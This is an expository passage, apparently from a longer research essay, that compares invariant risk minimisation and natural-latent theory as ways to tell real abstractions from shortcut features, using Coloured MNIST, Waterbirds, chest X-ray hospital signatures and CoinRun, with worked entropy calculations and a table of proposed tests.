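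Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a problem with IRM that arises even without neural networks or limited data. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits of input, one for shape and one for colour. With the original percentages, a simplified form of IRM, which keeps the fixed classifier, correctly learns to ignore colour. They then made shape the stronger signal. In training, shape disagreed with the label 10% of the time, and colour disagreed 20% or 25% of the time, depending on the environment. The table gives the squared loss for each method, including its loss in an environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

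| Method | 20% environment | 25% environment | 90% environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a fixed classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified method did worse than ordinary training when the colour correlation reversed. It requires only that no single rescaling of all the predictions would improve them, and a predictor that uses colour can meet this requirement if its errors cancel. In both training environments, the predictor was too confident when shape and colour agreed and not confident enough when they disagreed. All three methods would still assign the same labels and differ only in their confidence. The failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments. Kamath and colleagues also showed that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, since a predictor invariant across the true distributions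 may not be invariant across finite samples from them.

Kamath and colleagues cite two similar findings. Rosenfeld and others described a near-optimal solution to IRMv1 that does no better than ordinary training in environments far from the training ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in experiments that ordinary training with modern networks and data augmentation matched the best methods for generalising to new environments.

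On a different set of coloured digits, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM never outperformed ordinary training, while a greyscale network worked perfectly. Each label had two colours, and in one test their ratio changed from 60:40 to 40:60 between environments. If the labels shared no colours, colour determined the label in both environments, so IRM would not have discouraged a classifier from using it.

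No general assessment of IRM from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced these results. On this evidence, IRM's definition of invariance is more useful than the algorithm that approximates it.

### Colour and shape as natural latents

Colour and shape can be compared as candidate natural latents of two observables, the image and its label. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) notes that a coloured image contains exactly the same information as the uncoloured digit and the colour together. The image therefore determines both colour and shape, so the only redundancy error comes from inferring them from the label.

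Write $C$ for colour, $S$ for shape, $Y$ for the label and $p$ for the share of images whose colour disagrees with the label. If the two labels are equally common, the redundancy errors are

$$H(C \mid Y) = h(p), \qquad H(S \mid Y) = h(0.25) \approx 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

The mediation error of colour is the information that shape adds about the label once an observer knows the colour, and vice versa. Colour and shape disagree with each other in a share $q = 0.25(1-p) + 0.75p$ of the images, so

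$$I(S; Y \mid C) = h(q) - h(0.25), \qquad I(C; Y \mid S) = h(q) - h(p)$$

| Environment | Colour misses redundancy by | Colour misses mediation by | Shape misses redundancy by | Shape misses mediation by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% disagreement (training) | 0.469 bits | 0.070 | 0.811 | 0.412 |
| 20% disagreement (training) | 0.722 | 0.123 | 0.811 | 0.212 |
| 90% disagreement (test) | 0.469 | 0.070 | 0.811 | 0.412 |
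| Equal mixture of 10% and 90% | 1 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0 |

Colour has smaller errors than shape on both conditions in both training environments, so the spurious feature fits the definition better. It does so because colour predicts the label better than shape, which is also why an ordinary network prefers it. In the toy dataset of shapes and colours, by contrast, the two features tied because swapping them left the distribution unchanged.

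However, neither candidate is close to being a natural latent. At 10% disagreement, the image and label share 0.601 bits of information, so a constant has a mediation error of 0.601 bits. Colour's two errors add up to 0.539 bits, only slightly less than the constant's error, and shape's add up to 1.223 bits. At 20%, both colour and shape have larger total errors than a constant.

The label does better than colour or shape. It is an exact mediator, as in Waterbirds, and it misses redundancy by 0.399 bits at 10% disagreement and 0.599 bits at 20%. The label was an exact natural latent for the animal photographs, but it isn't one here because the random flips prevent anyone from reading it off the image with certainty.

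### The same errors with the opposite meaning

Colour has the same errors in the test environment as in the 10% training environment, because entropy measures how well one variable predicts another regardless of the direction of the relation. A colour that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time. An observer only has to read red as a sign that the label is probably 0, rather than probably 1 as in training.

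If the natural latent conditions apply to each environment separately, each can have its own mapping between colours and labels, whereas IRM requires one mapping for all of them. The mapping from the 10% environment would mislabel 90% of the test images, even though colour is an equally good candidate for a natural latent in both environments. The contrast is sharper when the associations are stronger. If colour and label disagreed on 1% of images in one environment and 99% in another, colour would fall short of the redundancy condition by only 0.081 bits in each.

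In an equal mixture of the 10% and 90% environments, colour gives no information about the label, so its redundancy error rises to one bit. Shape then has smaller errors than colour on both conditions. It overtakes colour as soon as colour disagrees with the label in more than 25% of all images. Adding images from the test environment to the pooled training set would cause this once they made up about 13% of the total.

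No mixture of the two training environments can produce this reversal. In any mixture, between 10% and 20% of the colours disagree with the label, so colour always has smaller errors than shape. IRM can reject colour using the same two environments because it compares the relation between colour and label across them, and the change from 80% to 90% agreement shows that the relation isn't fixed.

### Reweighting the environments

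Wentworth and Lorell have a theorem about such mixtures. They present it in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), and their motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. Suppose several distributions over the same observables combine in proportions $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1:

$$P[X] = \sum_j \alpha_j P_j[X]$$

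The rule $P[\Lambda \mid X]$, which gives the value of the latent for each set of observations, stays the same when the proportions change. If the latent is approximately natural over the mixture and remains so when the proportions change, the theorem implies that it is approximately natural over each component.

A commenter illustrated the idea with a trading firm that averages the predictions of several models of the stock market. If "market factors" are a natural latent for the average, and remain one however the firm weights its models, then every model must reflect those factors. If one model generates prices at random, giving it more weight will stop the factors from being a natural latent for the average.

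*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* considers two notions of robustness. Under the first, the approximation errors stay below $\epsilon$ for every choice of proportions. The result then follows immediately, because the proportions can give all the weight to a single component.

The second notion asks for less. The errors must be below $\epsilon$ at one particular set of proportions, and their gradient with respect to the proportions must be zero there, so that a very small change has almost no effect. The claimed conclusion is that each component's error is at most the mixture's error divided by that component's weight:

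$$\epsilon_j \le \frac{\epsilon}{\alpha_j}$$

For redundancy, this bound holds even without robustness. Learning which component of a mixture the data came from can only reduce an observer's uncertainty about the latent, so the mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of the components' errors. For colour, the equal mixture has an error of 1 bit, and each of its two components has an error of 0.469 bits.

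Mediation is harder, because mixing environments can hide a dependence between the observables, and Coloured MNIST contradicts the claimed bound. Suppose the two observables are colour and label, and the latent is a constant. Colour and label are independent in the equal mixture of the 10% and 90% environments, so the constant is an exact natural latent there. Its mediation error is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient is also zero, as the second notion requires. The bound then implies that the constant is an exact natural latent in each environment, but its mediation error is 0.531 bits in both.

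The proof goes wrong just after it applies Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of logarithms. It averages a logarithm involving one component over a different component and treats the result as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which would require the two components to be the same.

The theorem holds if we instead require the error to stay constant over a whole range of proportions. For observables with finitely many possible values, an error that is constant over such a range is constant for all proportions, so this stronger requirement reduces to the first notion.

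### What robustness keeps

The first notion excludes colour as a latent over image and label if one of the environments reverses the association, because colour's redundancy error is then 1 bit in some mixtures. But it doesn't select shape either. Shape's redundancy error is 0.811 bits in every mixture, and its mediation error ranges from 0 to 0.412 bits across mixtures of the 10% and 90% environments. Shape fails as a mediator because the image also shows the colour, which usually gives further information about the label. IRM requires only that the label depend on shape in the same way in every environment, not that shape account for all the information the image gives about the label.

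If the observables are parts of the digit, robustness doesn't remove colour. Suppose they are the left and right halves of the image, and each half contains some of the ink. Colour then satisfies redundancy but not mediation, as in the toy dataset. Digit and colour together would be an exact natural latent if each half were enough to recognise the digit and the halves had nothing else in common. With real handwriting, the latent would also have to include shared features such as slant and stroke thickness. These results hold in every mixture, because the environments differ only in how often each colour accompanies each digit.

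The hospital signature passes the same test. Over pairs of X-rays from different patients at the same hospital, the hospital was a natural latent to within a hundredth of a bit. This holds whatever the proportions of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, because Zech and colleagues' network recognised X-rays from both hospitals almost perfectly.

A reader suggested a more constructive use of the theorem, which might help to separate a shared feature from the objects that have it. If all the cars and all the apples in a collection are red, a latent that remains natural in every mixture of the two would have to drop whatever is specific to cars or to apples, leaving redness. Such a latent would also keep any spurious feature that all the components share, such as a watermark that a photographer put on every picture.

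### A million-bit channel

Robustness to mixtures also matters because two agents rarely have exactly the same predictive distribution, and the translation guarantee can fail badly when their distributions differ. Wentworth's counterexample shows this with a communication channel whose input $X_1$ and output $X_2$ are each a million bits long.

- Under $P_0$, the input is random and the output is an exact copy of it. The million-bit message is an exact natural latent.
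- Under $Q_0$, the input and the output are random and independent. The only exact natural latent is a constant, which contains no information.

One agent believes that the channel almost certainly works, and the other that it almost certainly doesn't, but each gives the opposite view a tiny probability:

$$P = (1 - 2^{-50})\,P_0 + 2^{-50}\,Q_0, \qquad Q = 2^{-50}\,P_0 + (1 - 2^{-50})\,Q_0$$

The first step is to measure how far apart the agents are. If the channel works, the output matches the input, and the first agent gave this pair of messages about $2^{50}$ times the probability the second did. If it doesn't, the ratio is reversed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is therefore about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with messages of a million bits.

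For the first agent, the input $X_1$ is an exact mediator, and its only redundancy error comes from the $2^{-50}$ chance that the output reveals nothing about a million bits, which amounts to about $2^{-30}$ bits, or a billionth of a bit. For the second agent, the constant satisfies redundancy exactly and misses mediation by about the same amount. Both agents therefore have excellent natural latents, but the first agent's latent contains a million bits of information about the channel and the second's contains none.

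This rules out any general promise that the difference between two agents' natural latents is at most some fixed multiple of the divergence between their distributions. For a channel of $N$ bits and a mixing probability of $2^{-M}$, the latents miss their conditions by about $N/2^M$ bits and differ by $N$ bits, while the divergence is about $M$ bits. (Wentworth's general formula puts the divergence at about $2^{-M}$, which conflicts with his own figure of 50 bits.)

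*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls this the main remaining loophole in the argument for natural latents, but adds that the agents could settle their disagreement by experiment, since they make different predictions. A reply in the discussion of *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* acknowledges that the theorems still don't always hold when agreement about the observables is only approximate. It says that a version based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which uses the lengths of computer programs, does hold in that case.

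Some readers of the counterexample questioned whether robustness is desirable. One pointed out that a single decisive experiment can provide few bits of information and still rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Another thought that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis, instead of looking for one latent over the mixture.

### A partial repair by resampling

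Wentworth offers a partial repair that constructs the latent in a different way. For each observable, the agent draws a new value from its distribution given all the others, and the new values together form the latent $X'$:

$$P[X' = x' \mid X = x] = \prod_i P[X_i = x'_i \mid X_{j} = x_{j} \text{ for all } j \ne i]$$

If the observables have a natural latent, this procedure keeps the latent's value, because it can be inferred from the other observables, and replaces the rest with fresh noise. The resampled latent almost always contains the message for the agent who trusts the channel, but is almost always random noise for the other agent.

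The two resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the channel. But if both agents consider the same value of the latent, their conclusions about the channel differ by only about 100 bits on average, so they disagree mostly about which values to expect. Wentworth later added a proof that a similar bound holds for any two distributions. He calls the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of observables, though this matters less with only two or three. He also suggested basing the theory on a single distribution instead.

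Gillen and Harwood disproved a related claim by Wentworth and Lorell, that resampling an existing latent (drawing a new value of it from one observable) approximately preserves redundancy when errors are measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) then proved that if errors are measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, no error of the new latent exceeds five times the sum of the original latent's errors.

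The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how well a single observation indicates which of two distributions it came from, and is at most 1 bit. In the channel example it is almost exactly 1 bit, because one look at the input and output shows whether they match. By this measure the two agents are about as far apart as possible, so the example no longer looks like near-agreement. Lorell was not sure whether the theory should switch to this measure, and his theorem does not establish that agents who are close by it have similar latents.

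### Scattered and grouped exceptions

The counterexample does not apply to every spurious correlation with rare exceptions, because a single yes-or-no feature is too small for it. Suppose that colour agrees with the label in all but a small share of training images, and that the two are unrelated in a new environment. Colour is then nearly a natural latent over colour and label in training, and a constant is a natural latent over them in the new environment. The divergence below is the average evidence that one image from the new environment gives against the training distribution.

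| Exceptions in training | Colour misses redundancy by | Divergence per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 9.0 |
| None | 0 | Infinite |

As exceptions become rarer, colour gets closer to being a natural latent in training. But the two latents differ by only 1 bit, which is less than the divergence in every row. The same holds for many images together if the exceptions occur independently. If one image in a million is an exception, then over 1,000 images the latents differ by about 1,000 bits and the distributions by about 9,000.

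The result is different when exceptions occur together, as in this smaller version of the million-bit channel. Suppose one observable is the colours of 1,000 images and the other is their labels. In training, every colour in a batch matches its label, except that one batch in a million has colours chosen at random. In the new environment, the proportions are reversed. The training latent then contains about 1,000 bits and misses redundancy by about 0.001 bits, while the divergence between the two distributions is only about 20 bits.

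Real shortcuts often fail for whole groups of images. A new hospital or set of camera locations can change the association for all of its images, as the reversed colours do in the test environment of Coloured MNIST. Two observers whose expectations are similar by the usual measure could therefore form very different latents if they disagree about whether one unusual source is typical. Scattered exceptions, like the mismatched birds in Waterbirds, cause this problem to a lesser degree.

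An observer who keeps learning can recover from such a disagreement quickly. The observer might expect 1% of images to have the wrong colour and give a probability of one in 1,000 that colour is meaningless in a new environment. Overcoming those odds takes about 10 bits of evidence. If colour is meaningless there, each image supplies 2.3 bits on average, so about five images would typically be enough. Arjovsky and colleagues' ordinary network did not learn from the test images, and it mostly followed colour throughout.

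## Tests that might separate real abstractions from shortcuts

In the training environments of Coloured MNIST, colour comes closer than shape to meeting both natural latent conditions. At least five extra conditions could be added to make the definition favour shape. A real abstraction might have to carry information about more of the world than a shortcut does, stay stable across environments, stand in the right causal relations, be learned by many different learners, or suit the purpose of the task.

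A test can evaluate either a feature, such as whether a photograph shows land or water, or the link between a feature and a label, such as the association of water with waterbirds. The results often differ.

### Reach

One reader objected that any dataset contains a vast number of natural latents. In a collection of dogs, one latent summarises what all the dogs have in common. The grey dogs with three legs have more in common than that, so they have their own latent, and so does almost any other group. A hundred dogs form more than $10^{30}$ groups. No system could learn a latent for each, so the theory needs some way to predict which latents a system will learn.

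The uniqueness of natural latents doesn't answer this objection, because it applies to one set of observables at a time. Part of the objection fails, though, because if an observer already knows that every dog in a group is grey and has three legs, those facts are constants and a latent contains no information about them. They matter only when the observer is unsure what kind of group the dogs come from, as with the photographs from two farms. Real datasets still contain many such groups. An X-ray comes from a particular hospital and department, and Zech and colleagues found signatures of both in the images.

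Defenders of the theory reply that different latents are natural over different parts of the world, and some of those parts are much larger than others. The features cats share are spread over all the world's cats, while one cat's genome is spread only over that cat's cells. The starting assumption is that a latent covering more of space and time is more likely to matter to any given agent, though an agent that expects to spend a lot of time near one cat has reason to set that assumption aside.

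To turn this into a test, we can define a latent's reach as the extent of the system over which it meets both conditions to within a chosen error. Wentworth and Lorell don't favor latents with wide reach. Their observables need not include everything the two agents can observe, so a latent may be natural over a very small part of the world.

The hospital signature does well on this measure. The NIH signature covers 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, while whether a particular patient has pneumonia concerns only that patient's X-rays, an average of 3.6. One could argue that it is fairer to compare the signature with pneumonia in general, which looks much the same in every hospital. That comparison favours the disease, but the same kind of comparison in Waterbirds favours the background, because land and water appear in far more photographs than waterbirds do.

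Reach works better as a test of links between features. Water backgrounds go with waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' training set, but less reliably in a larger collection that includes zoos and farmyards. Suppose that colour and label agree perfectly in 1% of all pictures and are unrelated in the rest. Over the whole collection, they agree 50.5% of the time and share only 0.00007 bits of information. The same dilution hides useful local knowledge, such as which animals visit a particular camera trap. The exception for nearby things would restore that knowledge, but it would also admit shortcuts based on Mount Sinai's scanners for a network used only at that hospital.

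A latent with the greatest possible reach would be natural over everything. Wentworth considered a theory of roughly this kind after finding the million-bit counterexample. In it, the environment follows some "true distribution", and both agents look for latents that are approximately natural over that distribution, as far as they can tell from the part they observe. Two agents with slightly different predictions would then at least be looking for latents of the same distribution.

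A test that relies on the true distribution has to specify what that distribution is. For CoinRun, the obvious choice is the program that generated the training levels, but that program always put the coin at the end, so the shortcut would also hold in the true distribution. For cows and camels, most of the cows would still be on grass even if the distribution included every photograph in the world.

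Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, assume a different distribution, which they call ideal. It contains cows and camels on every possible background, with equal weight on each combination, so the background gives no information about the animal. They acknowledge that nobody can collect such data in practice. The distribution also isn't defined until someone has listed the variables that might mislead a model, so choosing a "true" distribution this way assumes the answer that the reach test was supposed to find.

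### Stability across environments

A feature is stable if its approximation errors stay small in every environment. A link is stable if the feature predicts the label in the same way in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation is designed to find features with stable links. The hospital signature is a stable feature with an unstable link, and so is the colour of a digit when the observables are the two halves of the image.

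Requiring stable links can reject the core feature too. Suppose that a cloudy patch appears on 80% of X-rays of patients with pneumonia and on 10% of the others, at every hospital. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, the probability of pneumonia given a cloudy patch would be 81%. At NIH, where the rate was 1.2%, it would be 9%. This probability changes far more between the two hospitals than the probability of a label given a colour does between the two training environments of Coloured MNIST.

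One can repair the test by checking instead whether the chance of the feature given the label stays the same. The cloudy patch passes, because its chance given pneumonia is 80% at both hospitals. The hospital signature still fails, because the share of pneumonia cases that came from Mount Sinai ranged from 1% to 99% across the five sets of patients in which Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rates. However, the reversed test suits only labels that record a cause of the image. When annotators label what they see in a picture, it is more natural to hold fixed the chance of the label given the picture. Choosing between the two versions therefore takes some knowledge of what causes what.

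The result also depends on how someone has divided the data into environments. Zhou and colleagues give an example with a yes-or-no spurious feature $S$ and a yes-or-no label $Y$, in two groups of equal size:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $Y = 1$ when $S = 0$ | 50% | 0% |
| $Y = 1$ when $S = 1$ | 100% | 50% |

The feature $S$ raises the chance of $Y = 1$ by 50 percentage points in each of the two groups. If $S$ is equally common in both, it does the same in any mixture of them, so reweighting whole groups cannot remove the association. Group DRO fails here because it only reweights whole groups. Zhou and colleagues' method also reweights the examples within each group, and it was more robust than group DRO in their experiments on faces, sentence pairs and toxic comments.

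These tests also require choosing which environments count. *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) calls a feature spurious if its correlation with the output in training doesn't hold in all test distributions. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, point out that if "all" covers every possible distribution, every correlation would be spurious, because some possible distribution breaks it. The usual reply is to admit only realistic changes, which requires judging what is realistic, or only changes that leave the causes of the label alone, which requires a causal model.

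### Causation

In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2024) define non-spurious features by whether they cause the label, using a single dataset without separate environments. In their example, annotators have labelled photographs by whether they contain a dog. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog would change its label, but adding grass would not, however often grass and dogs appear together.

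Write $Z$ for the feature and $Y(Z = z)$ for the label that a picture would have had if someone had set the feature to $z$. A feature is non-spurious to the extent that it is a sufficient cause of the label:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(Z = z) = y \mid Z \ne z,\ Y \ne y\big)$$

This is the probability that turning the feature on would produce the label in a picture that has neither. Wang and Jordan also want representations to be efficient, which means that the feature should be a necessary cause:

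$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(Z \ne z) \ne y \mid Z = z,\ Y = y\big)$$

"Dog's face and four legs" is inefficient, because hiding one leg turns the feature off without making the dog any less of a dog. The probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient, PNS, has a lower bound that involves only interventions:

$$\mathrm{PNS} \ge P(Y = y \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z)) - P(Y = y \mid \mathrm{do}(Z \ne z))$$

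Here "do" means that someone sets the feature, instead of merely observing it.

In the Waterbirds training set, 85.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land, so observation alone gives a difference of 83.6 percentage points. If someone swapped the backgrounds and left the birds alone, no label would change and the difference would be zero. Swapping the birds would change every label. Geirhos and colleagues did something close to the background swap with texture when they gave an image of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, and people still mostly classified it by shape.

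The causal definition rejects the background only after someone has decided to hold the bird fixed, which is the assumption behind "left the birds alone". Many different pixel changes would make a picture show water. Wang and Jordan average over them while holding fixed a variable $C$, the unobserved common cause of the pixels, which they describe as something like the design of the image. If $C$ includes the species, the intervention changes only the background. If $C$ is a constant, their formula reduces to the ordinary conditional probability $P(Y \mid Z)$. Setting the background to water then also makes the bird more likely to be a waterbird, and the 83.6 points return.

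Wang and Jordan acknowledge that whether a feature is a necessary cause of a label similarly depends on the population. A visible face is a necessary cause of the label "dog" if none of the pictures without dog faces contain dogs, but not if the dogs without visible faces have mostly turned away, because annotators will still write "dog". When two features agree perfectly in training, as the coin and the end of the level do, the data also contain no examples for estimating the effect of changing only one.

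Chest X-rays fit the definition less well than dogs. Wang and Jordan assume that the label depends only on the image, but the pneumonia labels came from written reports, and the standard was looser at Mount Sinai. Sending a patient to Mount Sinai could therefore change both the X-ray and the label without changing the patient's lungs. Also, pneumonia causes the cloudy patch on the X-ray, so the patch can cause the label only by leading a radiologist to write "pneumonia".

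The hospital causes the signature in its X-rays. If Mount Sinai replaced its scanners, the X-rays taken there would change without affecting who has pneumonia. Many of the best examples of natural latents are also common causes. For example, the bias of a die explains what two runs of rolls share, and neither run causes the other. A causal test suited to such cases must check whether the latent causes the observables, and both the hospital and the die's bias pass it.

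Some shortcuts cause the label. For example, the sentence "Somebody is outdoors" follows from a photo caption about a man on a bicycle. Changing "Somebody" to "Nobody" is enough to change the label from entailment to contradiction. A classifier goes wrong when it relies on the negation without using the caption.

The causal test can also reject links that are worth keeping. Bell and Wang give the example of the correlation between the height of the tides and the brightness of the night, both of which depend on the phase of the moon. Moving the sea would not affect the moonlight, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. It is still stable, though, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. A defender of the causal test can reply that such a model would fail on cloudy nights, but this is a defect only if someone needs predictions then.

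### Convergence among learners

If a concept reflects the world rather than the quirks of one mind, other minds should arrive at it too. Wentworth and Lorell begin with evidence that this happens. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already narrowed down what it could refer to. Neural networks contain a good deal of structure that people can interpret, and engineers can often graft or merge parts of different networks.

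As a test, convergence is the redundancy condition with learners in place of observables. Let $R_k$ be the internal representation of learner $k$. The learners converge on $\Lambda$ if

$$H(\Lambda \mid R_k) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } k$$

Learners that train on the same biased data can converge on the bias. All 20 pathology models that Grisi and colleagues tested encoded the medical centre of a tissue slide well, so this feature comes close to passing a test of whether different models learn the same features. The networks that Li and colleagues tested with watermarks were also more accurate, on average, on images of cartons with the watermark.

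The test could require learners with independent training data. This helps with the watermark, since a network that never saw the carton images would have no basis for linking the watermark to cartons. It doesn't rule out the medical centre, which was also easy to predict from the embeddings of a network trained only on ordinary photographs. It also doesn't rule out the background of a photograph, because people and networks can both tell land from water.

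Fully independent datasets are also hard to obtain. Even with data as varied as satellite images, medical scans and holiday photographs, people designed all the instruments and decided where to point them. Adding more collections widens the range of what a model sees but doesn't remove the influence of those choices. The evidence may also be skewed, because researchers are more likely to notice and report features that look familiar. Neurons that respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars get less attention as evidence about convergence, since it isn't clear what another network would have to contain to match them.

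Adversarial examples show that different networks can classify an image the same way when people would classify it differently. These images have been altered, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a network gives a wrong answer, and an image made to fool one network often draws the same wrong answer from others. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network entirely on such images, each with a label that looked wrong to people. The network still classified ordinary photographs reliably, so the imperceptible patterns must carry some information about the correct labels. Critics replied that this information might have leaked from the network that had supplied the labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that it had, but argued that only the imperceptible patterns could have carried it.

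Such patterns may be real features of the data, noise, or what philosophers of science call artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument that processes it. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. An observer who knows about the Doppler effect can use the drop to work out the train's speed, but one who doesn't will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Because artefacts can be systematic and predictive, prediction alone won't separate them from features that were already in the world.

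One way to tell real abstractions from shortcuts is triangulation, which sociologists use when they don't fully trust any one of their methods. Researchers would train many kinds of network with different settings and put more trust in features that all of them find. This is a more careful version of the convergence test, but the networks need to differ in the right ways. If they all share the design choice that creates an artefact, they will all find the artefact. Early image generators, for example, often produced a faint checkerboard pattern, which researchers traced to the way the networks enlarged images.

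A hospital signature in a lung image is an artefact of this sort, because it comes from the scanner rather than the lungs. Triangulation between networks would not expose it, because the signature is already in the image that every network receives. Triangulation between scanners would expose it, and could use paired scans of the same tissue, as pathologists do.

Whether an artefact is a fault can depend on what it is used for. When engineers add smooth waves to build a signal with a sudden jump, the result overshoots beside the jump, however many waves they add. The overshoot helps to locate the jump but gives the wrong height. In a heartbeat recording, it might help someone measure the rhythm but mislead someone using the voltage to set a pacemaker.

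### Purpose

Bell and Wang looked at what machine learning researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. They surveyed 200 papers and analysed 65 of them closely. In statistics the word means that the correlation isn't causal, but researchers in machine learning seldom discuss causes directly. Bell and Wang found four other standards, which they illustrate with the pneumonia network that detected metal tokens:

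| Standard | The complaint about the network | A difficulty with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The token has nothing to do with the disease | The available labels may decide what is relevant |
| Generalisability | The network won't work at other hospitals | Someone must choose which new conditions count |
| Human-likeness | A doctor would not diagnose pneumonia this way | Many systems are supposed to outperform people |
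| Harmfulness | Misdiagnosis could hurt patients | Some harmful correlations are true |

Their example of relevance is an ImageNet photograph of a person posing with a catch, labeled "tench", a kind of fish. Only the pixels of the fish are relevant to the label, and ImageNet has no class for "angler" or "person". For harmfulness, they point out that much online abuse does mention minority groups, so the correlation is real. A filter that relies on it will remove innocent posts by members of those groups.

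The standards for calling a feature spurious can conflict. A company might want its program for screening job applications to judge candidates as a good recruiter would, but not to learn recruiters' prejudices. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user intended.

Purpose can still have a precise definition. Zhou and colleagues start from the label $Y$ that someone wants to predict. A representation $T(X)$ of the input is sufficient if the input adds nothing to it as a guide to the label, so that $P(Y \mid T, X) = P(Y \mid T)$. It is minimal if every other sufficient representation determines it. They take the minimal sufficient representation under the ideal distribution to be the robust features, and say that another representation $T'$ contains spurious features if

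$$H_{\text{ideal}}(T' \mid T) > 0$$

The requirements that Zhou and colleagues place on a representation are close to the natural latent conditions. A sufficient representation is a mediator between the input and the label, and a minimal one is the smallest mediator that the input determines. If the input and the label have an exact natural latent, the minimal sufficient representation is the same variable. Zhou and colleagues drop only the requirement that the label also determine the representation.

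This definition of "spurious" is very broad because it covers any feature that the robust features don't determine. A horse may stand on a racecourse or a beach, so the background is spurious. Whether the horse is lying down is also spurious, even if that never correlated with any label. In practice, researchers worry about the spurious features that also predict the label in training.

Zhou and colleagues then ask what a learner would find in the training distribution if only the mix of inputs differed from the ideal, with $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged. They prove that

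$$H_{\text{train}}(T_{\text{train}} \mid T_{\text{ideal}}) = 0$$

In training, the robust features determine everything in the learned representation. If every possible input also occurs in training, the learned representation is the robust one. A learner that found the exact minimal sufficient representation in such a dataset would ignore the background, however rarely bird and background were mismatched. Waterbirds includes both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the label depends only on the bird, so networks probably fail on it more because of how they learn from a limited number of pictures than because of what the distribution determines.

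The guarantee fails when some inputs never occur. In the toy dataset where shape and colour always agree, both are equally good minimal representations during training, but under an ideal distribution with all four combinations, colour has one bit of entropy given shape. The guarantee also doesn't apply to Coloured MNIST, because $P(Y \mid X)$ changes between environments.

The best objection to using purpose as a test is that it sorts every case correctly only because someone has already supplied the answer. It doesn't help a developer find shortcuts that nobody has thought of. The people who assembled the ImageNet photographs of cartons had no view on Chinese watermarks, and the watermark became a problem only when Li and colleagues noticed it. The reply is that people can often recognise a mistaken purpose without having listed it in advance, as when a person looked at two pictures of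 success in CoinRun and picked the one with the coin.

A reader of Wentworth's counterexample suggested building purpose into the theory from the start, because agents want abstractions to help them predict and control the world. Two distributions would then count as close if they lead an agent to similar actions, even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is large. By this measure, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" would be close in the training levels and far apart in levels with moved coins, so someone still has to specify which levels matter.

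### What each test rejects

The table applies the tests to the main cases. "Link" means the feature passes the test but its link to the label fails. Every link in the table would fail the purpose test, given the designers' intentions, so the last column instead names a task for which the feature would be the core feature.

| Feature | Reach | Stability | Causation | Convergence | Task that would make it core |
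|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a CoinRun level | Nothing, within the game | Nothing, until someone moves a coin | Link | Nothing | Finding the exit |
| Signature of a hospital or medical centre | Link | Link | Link | Nothing | Tracing an image to its source |
| Land or water behind a bird | Link, in part | Link | Link, if the species stays fixed | Nothing | Sorting landscapes |
| Texture of an animal | Nothing, among photographs | Link, if drawings count | Link | Link, if people count as learners | Recognising materials |
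| Watermark on cartons | Feature and link | Link | Link | Link, if the learners' data are independent | Finding the owner of a picture |
| Negation in a sentence | Feature and link | Link | Nothing, for some sentences | Nothing | Detecting denials |
| Colour of a digit | Link | Link | Link | Nothing | Reading a colour code |

The reach and convergence tests can sort features as well as links. Reach would discard the many latents that cover only an arbitrary group of dogs, and convergence would discard a variable that only one network happened to use. Neither test helps much with the features that mislead classifiers. Reach rejects the watermark and the negation because each occupies one place in the input, but it would reject a cloudy patch in one lung for the same reason.

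In these cases, tests based on stability, causation and purpose distinguish only between links from features to labels, not between the features themselves. The stability test needs outside information about which environments matter, and the causal test needs outside information about what to hold fixed. Purpose can't show that any feature in the table is a bad abstraction, because each one is the right one to use for some task.
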